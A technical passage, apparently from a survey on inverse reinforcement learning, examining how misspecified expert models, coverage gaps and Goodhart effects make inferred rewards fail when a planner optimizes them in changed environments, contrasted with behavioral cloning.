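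Two changes to the discriminator keep some information in it. Adversarial IRL includes the learner's action probability, $\pi$, in the discriminator's formula, $D = e^{f}/(e^{f} + \pi)$. When $D$ is one half, $f$ must equal $\log \pi$, so $f$ still describes the expert's choices. But without further restrictions, this $f$ is tied to the training dynamics, and Fu and colleagues found cases where, after the environment changed, it simply encouraged copying the expert. *DrS* (2024) trains the discriminator to separate successful trajectories from failed ones instead of the expert from the learner. It argues that, at convergence, the best actions still score higher than the others because bad actions appear only in failed trajectories. This requires a success signal, which plain demonstrations do not include.

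### Confident errors from a wrong model of the expert

Even when the demonstrations constrain a value, the algorithm may infer the wrong one if its model of how the expert chooses is wrong. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to accomplish an important goal on day 100. A reward for dull work predicts 99% of this person's actions. The correct explanation can predict all of them, but only if the model also gets the details of the plan right, and small mistakes in those details can lower its accuracy below 99%.

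Scoring models by likelihood can still favor the wrong explanation. Suppose the dull-work model assigns a probability of 99.9% to the actual action on each of the 99 dull days and 0.1% to the actual action on the last day. A goal-based model that assigns 93% to every actual action fits the whole record slightly worse, although none of its predictions is far off.

Then a shortcut to the goal appears. The person would take it, but the dull-work model predicts another 99 days of dull work. An agent that optimizes the inferred reward would also choose the dull work. Repeating the original observations wouldn't help, because each repetition would favor the wrong model by the same margin.

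Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that people working toward a goal differ in the details of their behavior from people who enjoy the work, so more detailed data would favor the right model. They think this is reasonable, but reply that in language modeling, simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure. This analogy doesn't establish how often IRL goes wrong in this way.

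In another simulation, a procrastinator named Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. After six days, an algorithm that assumed Alice acted optimally apart from random errors was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she finished it, the algorithm's estimate of how much she cared returned roughly to where it had started, because it attributed the whole sequence to random error. An algorithm that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for the near future, never became confident that she didn't care.

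*Human irrationality* (2021) compared how much reward inference suffers from an expert's irrational behavior and from a wrong model of that behavior. One of its simulated experts plans at most four steps ahead, so it walks to a nearby reward when a larger one is more than four steps away. An algorithm that assumes the expert is noisily optimal infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In random decision problems and a driving environment, assuming noisy optimality harmed inference far more than the irrationality did when the algorithm modeled it correctly.

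*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes improving the model of the expert either by adding known biases by hand or by learning the model from data. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a single dataset, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, is not enough to learn both the reward and how the expert departs from it.

### How much a small modeling error matters

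No model of human behavior will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it does in some cases but not in others. When actions are continuous, one can construct, for any dataset, an expert whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state, but for whom the squared error between the true reward parameters $\theta^*$ and the inferred $\tilde\theta$ exceeds half of the largest possible. The construction changes the expert's behavior at exactly the recorded actions, and Hong et al. consider it unlikely to occur in practice.

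Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with a constant $c$ that measures how strongly it curves. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where the right-hand side averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the expert's true policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed one $\tilde\pi$. Hong and colleagues tested this in gridworlds and a Lunar Lander game, using simulated experts with false beliefs about the dynamics, short-sighted experts, and a policy cloned from ten people. Better models of the expert consistently gave smaller reward errors. However, each experiment inferred a single number, such as the horizontal position of the landing pad. The form of the reward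 was already correct, which left very little for the demonstrations to get wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow any reward and reach a much more pessimistic answer. They prove that if the model of the expert is continuous, as both standard noisy models are, then no bound on the error below 1 can hold once the observed policy changes even slightly. An error of 1 is the distance between rewards that rank policies in opposite order. As in the example of the reversed reward, a noisy expert whose actions are all nearly equal in value behaves almost the same under the negative of its reward, so a tiny change in the observed policy can lead to inferring one reward instead of the other.

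Skalse and Abate also show that a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong dynamics can produce a reward almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose the expert discounts at 0.90 and the algorithm assumes 0.91. The algorithm can then add any potential-based shaping term for 0.91 without changing how well the reward fits the expert's behavior. If that term has a potential of 1,000 in some state, then at 0.90 it leaves a bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every arrival there. By contrast, an error of any size in the expert's noise level does not change the ranking of policies.

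The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions. Skalse and Abate's pessimistic theorems cover all reward functions, including ones with enormous shaping terms, and they accept that restricting the candidates might avoid some of these results, provided the true reward stays among those left. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward. An engineer who can reduce a task to a few well-understood parameters has some reason to expect that a better model of the expert will give a better reward, but there is much less reason to expect this for a large network fitted to raw observations.

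### Finding the errors by inspection

A reward can fit the demonstrations well and still have any of these errors, so some researchers have examined the reward itself. In an early attempt, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks by regression on the true reward along an expert's trajectories. This problem is easier than IRL and involves no model of the expert.

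In one gridworld, the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared at random in one of two corners. Michaud and colleagues computed how strongly the fitted reward network's output responded to each pixel and found that it depended almost entirely on the image after the move. Computing the true reward also requires the image before the move, because the agent hides the block when it covers it. They guessed that the network gave 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise, and tested this with hand-made images. The output was close to 1 with no goal block anywhere, close to 0 with two blocks when the agent had just covered one of them, and negative with many blocks.

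This reward still worked in a second gridworld with goals in both corners. Its outputs there were very different from the true reward's, but it still gave a slightly higher value to covering a goal than to not covering one, and agents trained on it did about as well as those trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues note that it would fail if the gridworld had an object that deletes all the goals, because the agent would head for that object and earn nothing.

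The learned reward for the Atari game Seaquest relied on a similar shortcut, responding mainly to the score display. In Breakout it responded to the ball instead, because the score updates one step too late to help. Hiding the score made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but an agent trained on it still achieved a return of 540, against 934 for an agent trained on the true reward with the score hidden. With the score visible, the two agents achieved 712 and 1,746. Inspecting the reward therefore showed what it depended on but did not predict how much return an agent would lose. A large change in output can be harmless, as when every reward doubles, while swapping the values of the two best states can change the whole plan.

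### Choosing the generalization with language

Another response is to bring in outside knowledge about which features matter. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, do so with a regularizer. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and the state has 19 numbers. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). Training then adds the penalty

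$$\sum_{s}\;\sum_{j:\,m_j=0} \big|\,r_\theta(\tilde s_j, \ell) - r_\theta(s, \ell)\,\big|,$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction and $\tilde s_j$ is the state with random noise added to its $j$th number. The penalty discourages the reward from changing when an irrelevant number does. The method beat earlier language-based IRL by up to 15% with up to 4.7 times less data.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) handles unseen objects by changing the reward's input and leaving the reward itself unchanged. For example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot later finds molding clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The reward may depend on whether an object is a paintbrush when the person meant art supplies, and in any case its output for clay is arbitrary.

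GIFT first gives a language model the person's demonstrations alongside reference trajectories, such as the shortest path in the same scene, and asks what intent would explain the difference. Given the inferred intent $\hat\omega$, the language model then matches each new state $s'$ to the most similar training state,

$$f_{\hat\omega}(s') = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}^{\text{train}}} K(s, s' \mid \hat\omega),$$

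where $K$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. In practice it makes a yes-or-no judgment about each object, replacing it with a training object that plays the same role or labeling it a distractor. The robot's pose and other continuous quantities stay as they are. The old reward then scores the translated trajectory with no retraining. If the intent is to pack art supplies, clay counts as a paintbrush and a toothbrush is a distractor. If the intent is to set aside painting supplies, clay is a distractor too.

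Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, keeping the test objects out of training. They compared GIFT with matching by image similarity, by text similarity, and by a language model without the inferred intent. For pairs of trajectories, they measured how often the translated reward scored the one the person would prefer higher. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and storing items in a drawer, and by 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill.

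Among the other methods, image similarity confused a paintbrush with a broomstick, text similarity confused it with a toothbrush, and both rated clay as unlike a paintbrush. Tuning their thresholds on the test answers only replaced one kind of mistake with another. When given no intent, the language model often classed relevant objects as irrelevant. On a physical Franka arm, GIFT again favored packing the clay and storing a phone with the valuables.

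GIFT still fills in the missing values from a prior, now the language model's estimate of what people usually want. This is far better than a choice of units, but the same demonstration can support both "art supplies" and "painting supplies", and Amin and colleagues report that the inferred intent can vary unpredictably in how general it is. The method doesn't abstain when unsure, and it received clean symbolic descriptions of the objects. It treats an object that matters for a reason outside the inferred intent as a distractor. Amin and colleagues bound the error that the translation adds, by a constant times the total dissimilarity between the new states and their matches, but the bound assumes a smooth similarity measure and the implementation uses a yes-or-no one. The win-rate and robot tests also scored trajectories from prepared sets, so they provide little evidence about what happens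 when a planner searches freely for the trajectory with the highest translated reward.

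## Why planning in a changed environment steers toward reward errors

A planner searches all the policies possible in the new environment and keeps the one with the highest inferred return. If an error makes a state look better than it is, the planner becomes more likely to choose a policy that reaches that state.

### A shortcut through a marsh

An expert drives to a goal along a road five cells long. Each road cell gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives 10, so the trip returns 5, ignoring discounting. A fence keeps everyone out of the marsh beside the road, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about the marsh's reward. The fitted reward for a marsh cell is 0, as it would be if a regularizer pulled unconstrained values toward zero, but the true reward is −20. Then someone removes the fence, opening a path to the goal through two cells of marsh.

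| Route | Inferred return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 | 5 |
| Marsh | 10 | −30 |

The planner takes the marsh, which scores 10 under the inferred reward but −30 under the true one, 35 worse than the road. No test on the old map would have exposed the error, because with the fence up the inferred reward leads to the right behavior.

Any inferred value below −2.5 per cell would have kept the robot on the road, so the reward could have been too high by as much as 17.5 per cell without doing any harm. Underestimating the reward does much less harm. If the new path were paved, with a true reward of −1 per cell, and the fitted reward were −20, the robot would stay on the road and earn 5 instead of 8. It would lose the same 3 if the fitted reward were −2,000. When the robot undervalues a new route, it loses at most that route's advantage over the routes it already knows, but its loss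 from overvaluing a route depends on how bad the route really is.

### The loss as a difference between two errors

This reasoning works for any reward and any environment. Write the inferred reward as the true reward plus an error, $\hat r = r + e$. The return is a sum of rewards weighted by visits, so the inferred return of a policy in the new environment is

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + E(\pi), \qquad E(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho'_\pi(s,a)\, e(s,a),$$

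where $\rho'_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure under the new dynamics. Let $\hat\pi$ be the planner's policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy. The planner chose $\hat\pi$ because $\hat J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi^*)$. Substituting the first equation into this and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; E(\hat\pi) - E(\pi^*).$$

The planner's loss is at most the error that its own policy collects minus the error that the best policy collects. The exact loss is this bound minus the estimated advantage of the planner's policy over the best one, $\hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi^*)$. The planner's policy collects an error of 40 in the marsh, while taking the road collects none, so the bound is 40. The estimated advantage is 5, so the loss is 35.

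An error that is the same everywhere cancels out of the difference between two policies' total errors, as does potential shaping for the new dynamics, but shaping for the old dynamics does not. After the electrician swaps the wires in the two-button example, the robot that keeps pressing green in the hall collects an error of 0.9 per step, or 9 in total. The best policy moves to the charging room, where the shaped reward is too low by 1 per step, so its total error is −9. The bound is therefore 18, the imagined advantage is 9, and the actual loss is 9. Half of the bound comes from undervaluing the best policy, so only lowering the rewards that are too high would not make the bound small.

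The inequality still holds if the planner earns an entropy bonus, since the bonus doesn't depend on the reward. In that case Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound that is tighter for small errors. The loss is at most a constant times the squared size of $e$, after removing any part of $e$ that is shaping under the new dynamics. This bound also accounts for their reversed reward, which differs from the true reward only by shaping in the first training environment but, after the same adjustment, is about 1.51 away from it in the new one.

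Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give a one-sided condition for safe planning. If the inferred reward never exceeds the true reward, $E(\hat\pi)$ can't be positive, and the loss is at most the amount by which the inferred reward undervalues the best policy. The inferred reward then has to be accurate only where a good policy goes. They stress that the guarantee fails if the inferred reward can be too high, even when it is accurate for a near-optimal policy. The marsh reward is an example, since it is exactly right along the whole road.

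### Accuracy where the expert went

Fitting a reward to demonstrations at best keeps $e$ small on average over the states the expert visited under the old dynamics. Suppose the error is 10 in a state where the expert spent 0.1% of its time, and zero everywhere else. The average error is then only 0.01. If the new plan spends half its time in that state, the average error rises to 5 per step.

The link between the two averages is a density ratio, which compares how often the new plan visits a state-action pair with how often the expert did. With occupancy measures scaled to sum to one,

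$$\sum_{s,a} \rho'_{\hat\pi}\,|e| \;\le\; \Big(\max_{s,a} \frac{\rho'_{\hat\pi}(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}\Big) \sum_{s,a} \rho_E\,|e|.$$

The ratio here is 500, so 0.01 is multiplied to 5. For the marsh, the denominator is zero, so even perfect accuracy on the road does not limit the error.

During training, the IRL algorithm lowers the reward wherever the learner goes more often than the expert. But the learner can only explore the old environment. It never enters the marsh while the fence is up, so the algorithm never corrects the reward there.

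Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from a fixed dataset, relies on limits to the same ratio. Zhao and colleagues adapt one of these limits to IRL. They require the ratio of the evaluated policy's visits to the data-collecting policy's visits to be small on average, rather than at every pair. The number of recorded episodes that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to that average. The average is infinite if the evaluated policy visits even one pair that the data-collecting policy never visits.

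### What has to be covered for a known target

An engineer who knows the target environment doesn't need the inferred reward to be accurate everywhere. Hao and colleagues study the case where the engineer has demonstrations from an entropy-regularized expert in the source environment and ordinary transitions, without rewards, from the target. They remove the shaping ambiguity by assuming that the engineer knows the reward for one action in each state, such as doing nothing.

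Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be the distributions of state-action pairs in the source and target data. Let $d_2^*$ be the occupancy measure of the best target policy when it starts from pairs in the target data. The main coverage condition is that, for finite constants $\kappa_2$ and $\kappa_{12}$ and every state-action pair,

$$\frac{d_2^*(s,a)}{\rho_2(s,a)} \le \kappa_2, \qquad \frac{d_2^*(s,a)}{\rho_1(s,a)} \le \kappa_{12}.$$

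The limit $\kappa_2$ means that the target data show what happens wherever the best policy goes, and the limit $\kappa_{12}$ means that the demonstrations provide evidence about the reward there. If $\kappa_{12} = 20$, a pair that takes up 10% of the best policy's time must make up at least 0.5% of the demonstrations. The expert must also take the action with the known reward often enough.

The marsh fails this test even though the best route avoids it. The target policy in this theory is entropy-regularized, so it gives every action some probability and sometimes enters the marsh. The demonstrations never enter it, and collecting more of them on the road doesn't help.

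Even when the data cover the best policy, the planner's own policy can still collect reward errors. The obvious method infers the reward first and then plans with it, and Hao and colleagues need two more assumptions for it. The demonstrations must cover everything in the target data, and the target data must cover the policies that lie between the best one and the one the planner finds. Their alternative needs neither assumption because it solves for the reward and the target plan together. This cancels, to first order, the fitting error that the two-step method treats as reward when it plans.

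The resulting guarantees improve slowly with more data. The bound on the squared error of the target action values is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of transitions, and the bound on the loss is proportional to the unsquared error. Halving the bound on the loss therefore takes 16 times as much data from each environment.

Hao and colleagues tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, and changed how patients respond in the target version. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the squared error in the value of a state averaged 83.4 for the two-step method and 6.7 for the joint method. Almost all of the 83.4 came from wrong values for the actions that the planned policy selected. But the loss in return was nearly identical, at 0.171 for the two-step method and 0.168 for the joint method. Most of the error probably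 affected the competing actions in a state about equally, and so would have canceled when the planner compared them. The altered simulator also allowed the same transitions as the original, so the experiment had no equivalent of the marsh.

If the target dynamics are unknown, the demonstrations have to constrain the reward for any dynamics the agent might face. Villin and colleagues' method first cycles through the dynamics in which an expert is available to get a reliable first estimate, then picks the dynamics that will most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. Their guarantee holds for any target dynamics, and the number of demonstrations it requires doesn't grow with the number of dynamics available.

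### Choosing the best of many overestimates

The road robot had one new route, and the inferred reward for that route happened to be far too high. With many new routes, large overestimates become likely even if the errors are zero on average. Suppose several options have the same true value and their inferred values have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$. A randomly chosen option has an expected error of zero, but the option with the highest inferred value has an expected error of about $1.5s$ with 10 options, $2.5s$ with 100 and $3.2s$ with 1,000.

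Removing the fence might open several paths, each with a true return of 0, while the road still returns 5. If the errors in the paths' inferred returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 4, a single new path has an 11% chance of looking better than the road. The chance that at least one does is 67% with 10 new paths and over 99% with 50. With 50 paths, the planner therefore almost always leaves the road, even though the typical error for each path is no larger.

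The errors of real plans are correlated. Two routes that share most of their cells share most of their errors, and the shared part doesn't affect the choice between them. If the errors of every pair of options have a correlation of 0.75, the expected overestimate of the winner is half what it would be with independent errors, or about $1.25s$ for 100 options. Treating every possible route as an independent option therefore exaggerates the problem, since an environment may have millions of routes through a few dozen kinds of terrain.

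Options also differ in true value, so part of a high inferred value is usually real. Majka and El-Mhamdi calculated how large this part is when the error and the true value are correlated. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), they take both to be normal with mean zero, with variances $a$ for the true value and $b$ for the error and covariance $c$. Among options whose inferred value exceeds a high threshold $m$, the expected true value is about

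$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; m.$$

With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and no correlation, 80% of the apparent value is real. A covariance of +1 lowers this share to 71%, because good options then tend to be overrated. A covariance of −1 raises the share from 80% to 100%.

Their result assumes that the true values vary more than the errors do, but the same fraction applies to any two jointly normal quantities, and it can be negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, it is −0.25, so the options that look best are worse than average. IRL could easily produce such a negative correlation. Experts avoid bad places, so demonstrations provide little information about them, and a regularizer that pulls their rewards toward zero overrates the worst places the most.

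Searching for options with high inferred value can be useless when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider options whose true value and error are independent, and keep only those whose inferred value exceeds a threshold. If the errors have sufficiently thin tails and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of these options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have heavy tails and the true values have much lighter ones, the expected true value falls back to the average over all options, because a very high inferred value then nearly always comes from a huge error and carries almost no information about the true value.

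The accuracy a measure needs also depends heavily on the tails of its error distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but calculates that with thicker tails, safely selecting the top 1% of options can require a correlation of 0.99995 between the measure and the goal.

When errors are heavy-tailed and correlated with the true value, selecting options for high inferred value can be worse than choosing at random. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the true value is never negative and averages 1, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the true value is smallest. For one setting of their parameters, options with an inferred value above 100 have an expected true value of about 0.0001, and doubling the threshold divides this by about four. Capping the reward limits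 how extreme the errors can get, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded error can still behave like a heavy-tailed one if its largest values are big enough.

In sequential tasks, optimizing an imperfect reward often improves true performance at first, then lowers it after a critical point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tested imperfect rewards in a wide range of environments and often found this pattern. The title refers to the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

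### Rewards that fail to train a fresh agent

A learned reward can fail in this way even in an unchanged environment, if a new agent trains on it from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using rewards learned from preferences between pairs of short clips of behavior instead of from demonstrations. In their training loop, an agent called the sampler trains on the current reward and produces new clips, a simulated judge that knows the true reward compares them, and the algorithm updates the reward. When the loop ended, they froze the reward, trained a randomly initialized agent called the relearner on it, and scored both agents with the true reward.

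McKinney and colleagues ran one experiment in HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Training the sampler for longer improved its performance but made the relearners perform worse.

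The suspected cause is the mix of clips. A well-trained sampler produces almost nothing but good running, so the reward is never trained to distinguish falling over from starting to run. The sampler no longer needs that part of the reward, but a relearner that begins with random movements does. This explanation remained a hypothesis in HalfCheetah, and in a small gridworld, training the sampler for longer did not harm the relearners.

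A second gridworld showed the failure more directly. A wall with a gap two cells wide divided its 20×20 grid in half, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inside half. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the clips showed little of the outside half, and the reward networks often gave some outside cells very high values. Over 20 runs with a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, and some of these earned almost no reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about equally well with one network or five, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed this difference.

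Testing the jointly trained policy hides such failures for two reasons. First, the policy learned from the sequence of rewards produced during training, so its success doesn't show that a policy could learn the task from the final reward alone. Second, it stays where the algorithm has recently gathered data and corrected the reward, so the test misses overvalued cells elsewhere. A fresh agent visits a much wider range of states early in training, and an exact planner takes every state into account.

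Rewards inferred from demonstrations can fail in the same way. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gave an adversarial IRL method 100 expert trajectories for each of several simulated robots, then trained new agents on the final reward in the original environment. The four-legged Ant ended with a negative true return, and the other robots stopped improving well below the expert's level. Older IRL algorithms trained a policy to completion on every candidate reward, which checked that the reward could train an agent. Newer ones skip this check because they save computation by improving the policy only slightly each time the reward changes.

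Sapora and colleagues repaired the rewards by training the discriminator on all of the learner's past behavior as well as its latest, averaging five discriminators, and occasionally restarting the learner from scratch. New agents trained on the repaired rewards did much better in the original environment. They also beat behavioral cloning when 5% of actions were random and when the robots had limbs of different lengths. Such changes alter how a robot has to move, but they don't give it access to a region like the marsh.

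The failure does not occur with every method. *f-IRL* (2020) inferred rewards from a single expert trajectory and trained fresh agents on them to convergence. Rewards from both its own method and maximum entropy IRL led to near-expert performance. A developer therefore has to retrain an agent to find out whether a particular reward works, and success in the old environment does not show that the reward will work in the new one.

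### A second error from the dynamics model

So far the planner has known the new dynamics exactly. In practice it often has to learn them, and its model will contain errors of its own. Let $M(\pi)$ be the amount by which the model overstates a policy's return, using the inferred reward for both the model and the real environment. The planner now maximizes $J(\pi) + E(\pi) + M(\pi)$, and the earlier argument gives

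$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[E(\hat\pi) - E(\pi^*)\big] + \big[M(\hat\pi) - M(\pi^*)\big].$$

The planner therefore favors policies whose consequences the model gets wrong in a flattering way, just as it favors states with inflated rewards.

An error in the inferred reward and an error in the model of the environment can be harmful together even when each would be harmless alone. In the delivery robot example, suppose the inferred reward for entering the courtyard behind the locked gate is 100, when the true reward is 0. If the model correctly represents the gate as locked, the robot ignores the courtyard. Now suppose the model wrongly gives each push on the gate a 5% chance of opening it. With the correct reward of 0, the robot still ignores the gate. With both errors, each push reduces the reward by 1 but appears to add 5 on average, so the robot keeps pushing and never delivers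 anything.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a dynamics model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a model avoids all such reversals only if it ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same return. The same theorem applies to rewards, so an inferred reward that ranks any two of these policies incorrectly must also reverse some pair, unless it rates them all equally.

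These theorems don't establish that a planner will choose a badly overrated policy. A reversal between two poor policies does no harm, and one between two nearly equal policies does very little. The paper therefore also bounds the size of the reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective planning horizon, and let $\delta$ be the largest probability by which the model can misjudge what follows an action. Rearranging the paper's formula, there is no pair of policies that the model and the real environment rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than

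$$\varepsilon = \frac{H(H-1)}{H - 1 + 1/\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this margin is 0.83 out of a highest possible return of 10. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases it to about 50 out of 100. These are worst cases, but they show how quickly small model errors can build up over a long plan.

Shortening the planning horizon to limit the damage from errors in an inferred reward can itself lead to the wrong policy, because the planner then uses a different discount factor from the expert's.

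## Why a copied policy usually does less damage, and when it does not

Behavioral cloning does not infer a reward, so a planner has nothing to optimize. A robot running a cloned policy can still do badly in a new environment, but its loss tends to grow with the size of the change, and no search steers it toward the situations where its mistakes are worst.

### How the loss grows with the change

On an icy path, each of the delivery robot's attempts to move forward succeeds only some of the time. A robot that copies the expert perfectly (a copier) takes the path even when it is icy. A planner knows exactly how icy the path is but uses an inferred reward of −2 for the lawn, which fits the demonstrations as well as the true −5 does.

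| Attempts that succeed | Best true return | Copier's loss | Planner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −2.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −2.87 | 0 | 2.63 |
| 80% | −3.06 | 0 | 2.44 |
| 20% | −5.5 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 10% | −5.5 | 2.48 | 0 |
| 0% | −5.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

Once fewer than about 27% of attempts succeed, the lawn is the better route, and the copier's loss grows steadily as the ice gets worse. The planner's loss appears almost at once, because its inferred reward understates the penalty for crossing the lawn, and even a light frost makes the lawn look better than the path. That loss disappears when the ice is bad enough that crossing the lawn is the right choice. So the planner does better than the copier in severe ice, but only because the lawn's true penalty isn't very large. If the lawn's true reward were −20, the planner would lose 16.1 in the lightest frost in the table, and the copier would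 lose nothing at any level of ice.

The copier's loss has a general limit that doesn't involve an inferred reward. Let $J$ be the return in the old environment and $J'$ the return in the new one, both under the true reward. Let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy in the new environment. Then

$$J'(\pi^*) - J'(\pi_E) = \big[J'(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_E)\big] + \big[J(\pi_E) - J'(\pi_E)\big].$$

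If the expert was optimal, the middle bracket can't be positive. Each outer bracket is the change in one fixed policy's return when the dynamics change. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the new dynamics shift at most $\delta$ of the probability over next states after any action, each outer bracket is at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a perfect copy loses at most 1.8 of a possible return of 10.

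A planner can lose return in cases where a copied policy does not. When the two-button robot's green button fails 1% of the time in the hall, pressing green is still the best choice, so a robot that copies the policy loses nothing and earns a return of about 9.0. A planner whose inferred reward is +10,000 for pressing green and staying in the hall keeps going back to press green again, and its true return falls to about 4.7.

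The limit on the copier's loss is useful only when the change is small everywhere. A barrier across a road completely changes the result of one action, so $\delta = 1$, and the limit then exceeds the highest possible return. The limit also grows with the range of the true reward, so even a small new chance of driving off a cliff can greatly reduce a copier's return.

### What a cloned policy does in an unfamiliar state

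The copier in the table was perfect, but a real cloned policy is usually a neural network fitted to recorded states, and it has to output something even in states unlike any of them. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, often drift toward one fixed output as the input becomes less familiar. This output is close to the one that would minimize the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. The drift appeared on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants that each layer adds came to dominate the output.

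For a cloned policy with a few discrete actions, the best constant guess is to choose each action as often as the expert did. If the expert drove straight 90% of the time, the policy would mostly drive straight in an unfamiliar scene. For a continuous steering angle fitted by squared error, the best constant guess is the average angle, which can be a bad choice. If the expert passes trees on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the average angle steers into the tree. However, Kang and colleagues tested classifiers and regression models, not control policies, and they found exceptions, including inputs designed to cause errors.

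Some robot policies replay recorded actions instead of blending them. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, studied a common type of policy that generates a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one. They trained it on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different position. They then tested it with the cup between training positions, with the cup moving through a region missing from the data, with the cup outside the fixed camera's view, and with distracting images, including pictures of a cat and a dog. In each test, the robot almost exactly replayed one of its recorded action sequences. With the distracting images, it replayed the same one or two sequences.

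He and colleagues don't claim that the replayed actions were good, and they think training on much more data might produce real generalization. They also built a lookup table that finds the training image most similar to the current one and replays its actions. On fairly small datasets, it matched the original policy with less than 1% of the memory and computing time. It can also raise a warning when even the most similar image is too different, so that an operator could stop the robot.

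Neither blending nor replaying compares places by their inferred reward. The planner that compared 50 new paths beside the road usually chose a badly overrated one. A mistake or a gust of wind may also put a copier on a new path, but that path is not especially likely to be overrated.

Falling back on an average does not make a reward safe in the same way. The expert collects −1 five times and 10 once on the road beside the marsh, an average of 0.83 per cell. A reward network that fell back on this average would assign 0.83 to a marsh cell whose true reward is −20, so the planner would overvalue the marsh even more than it did with an estimate of 0.

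Designers can sometimes choose a safer fallback. Kang and colleagues trained models to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction of the reward for naming any class is −3.5, so a model that falls back on that prediction abstains, which earns 0. A cloned policy can fall back on stopping only if the expert sometimes stopped.

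### Small mistakes that compound

Even in the environment where the expert worked, a cloned policy's mistakes can build up. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that it picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. For a task of $T$ steps, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on total cost,

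$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The policy can make a mistake at any of its $T$ steps, and after one it may spend all its remaining steps in unfamiliar states. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the error bound $\epsilon$ doesn't apply in those states, because supervised learning guarantees accuracy only on inputs like the training data.

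Suppose a car makes a mistake with probability 0.001 per step and can never get back on the road. On average, it spends 4.9 steps of a 100-step trip off the road and 368 steps of a 1,000-step trip. A car that always recovered after one step would average 0.1 and 1 steps off the road on the same trips. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound on lost reward as $\min\{T, \epsilon T^2\}$, since the policy can't lose more than the total reward for the task.

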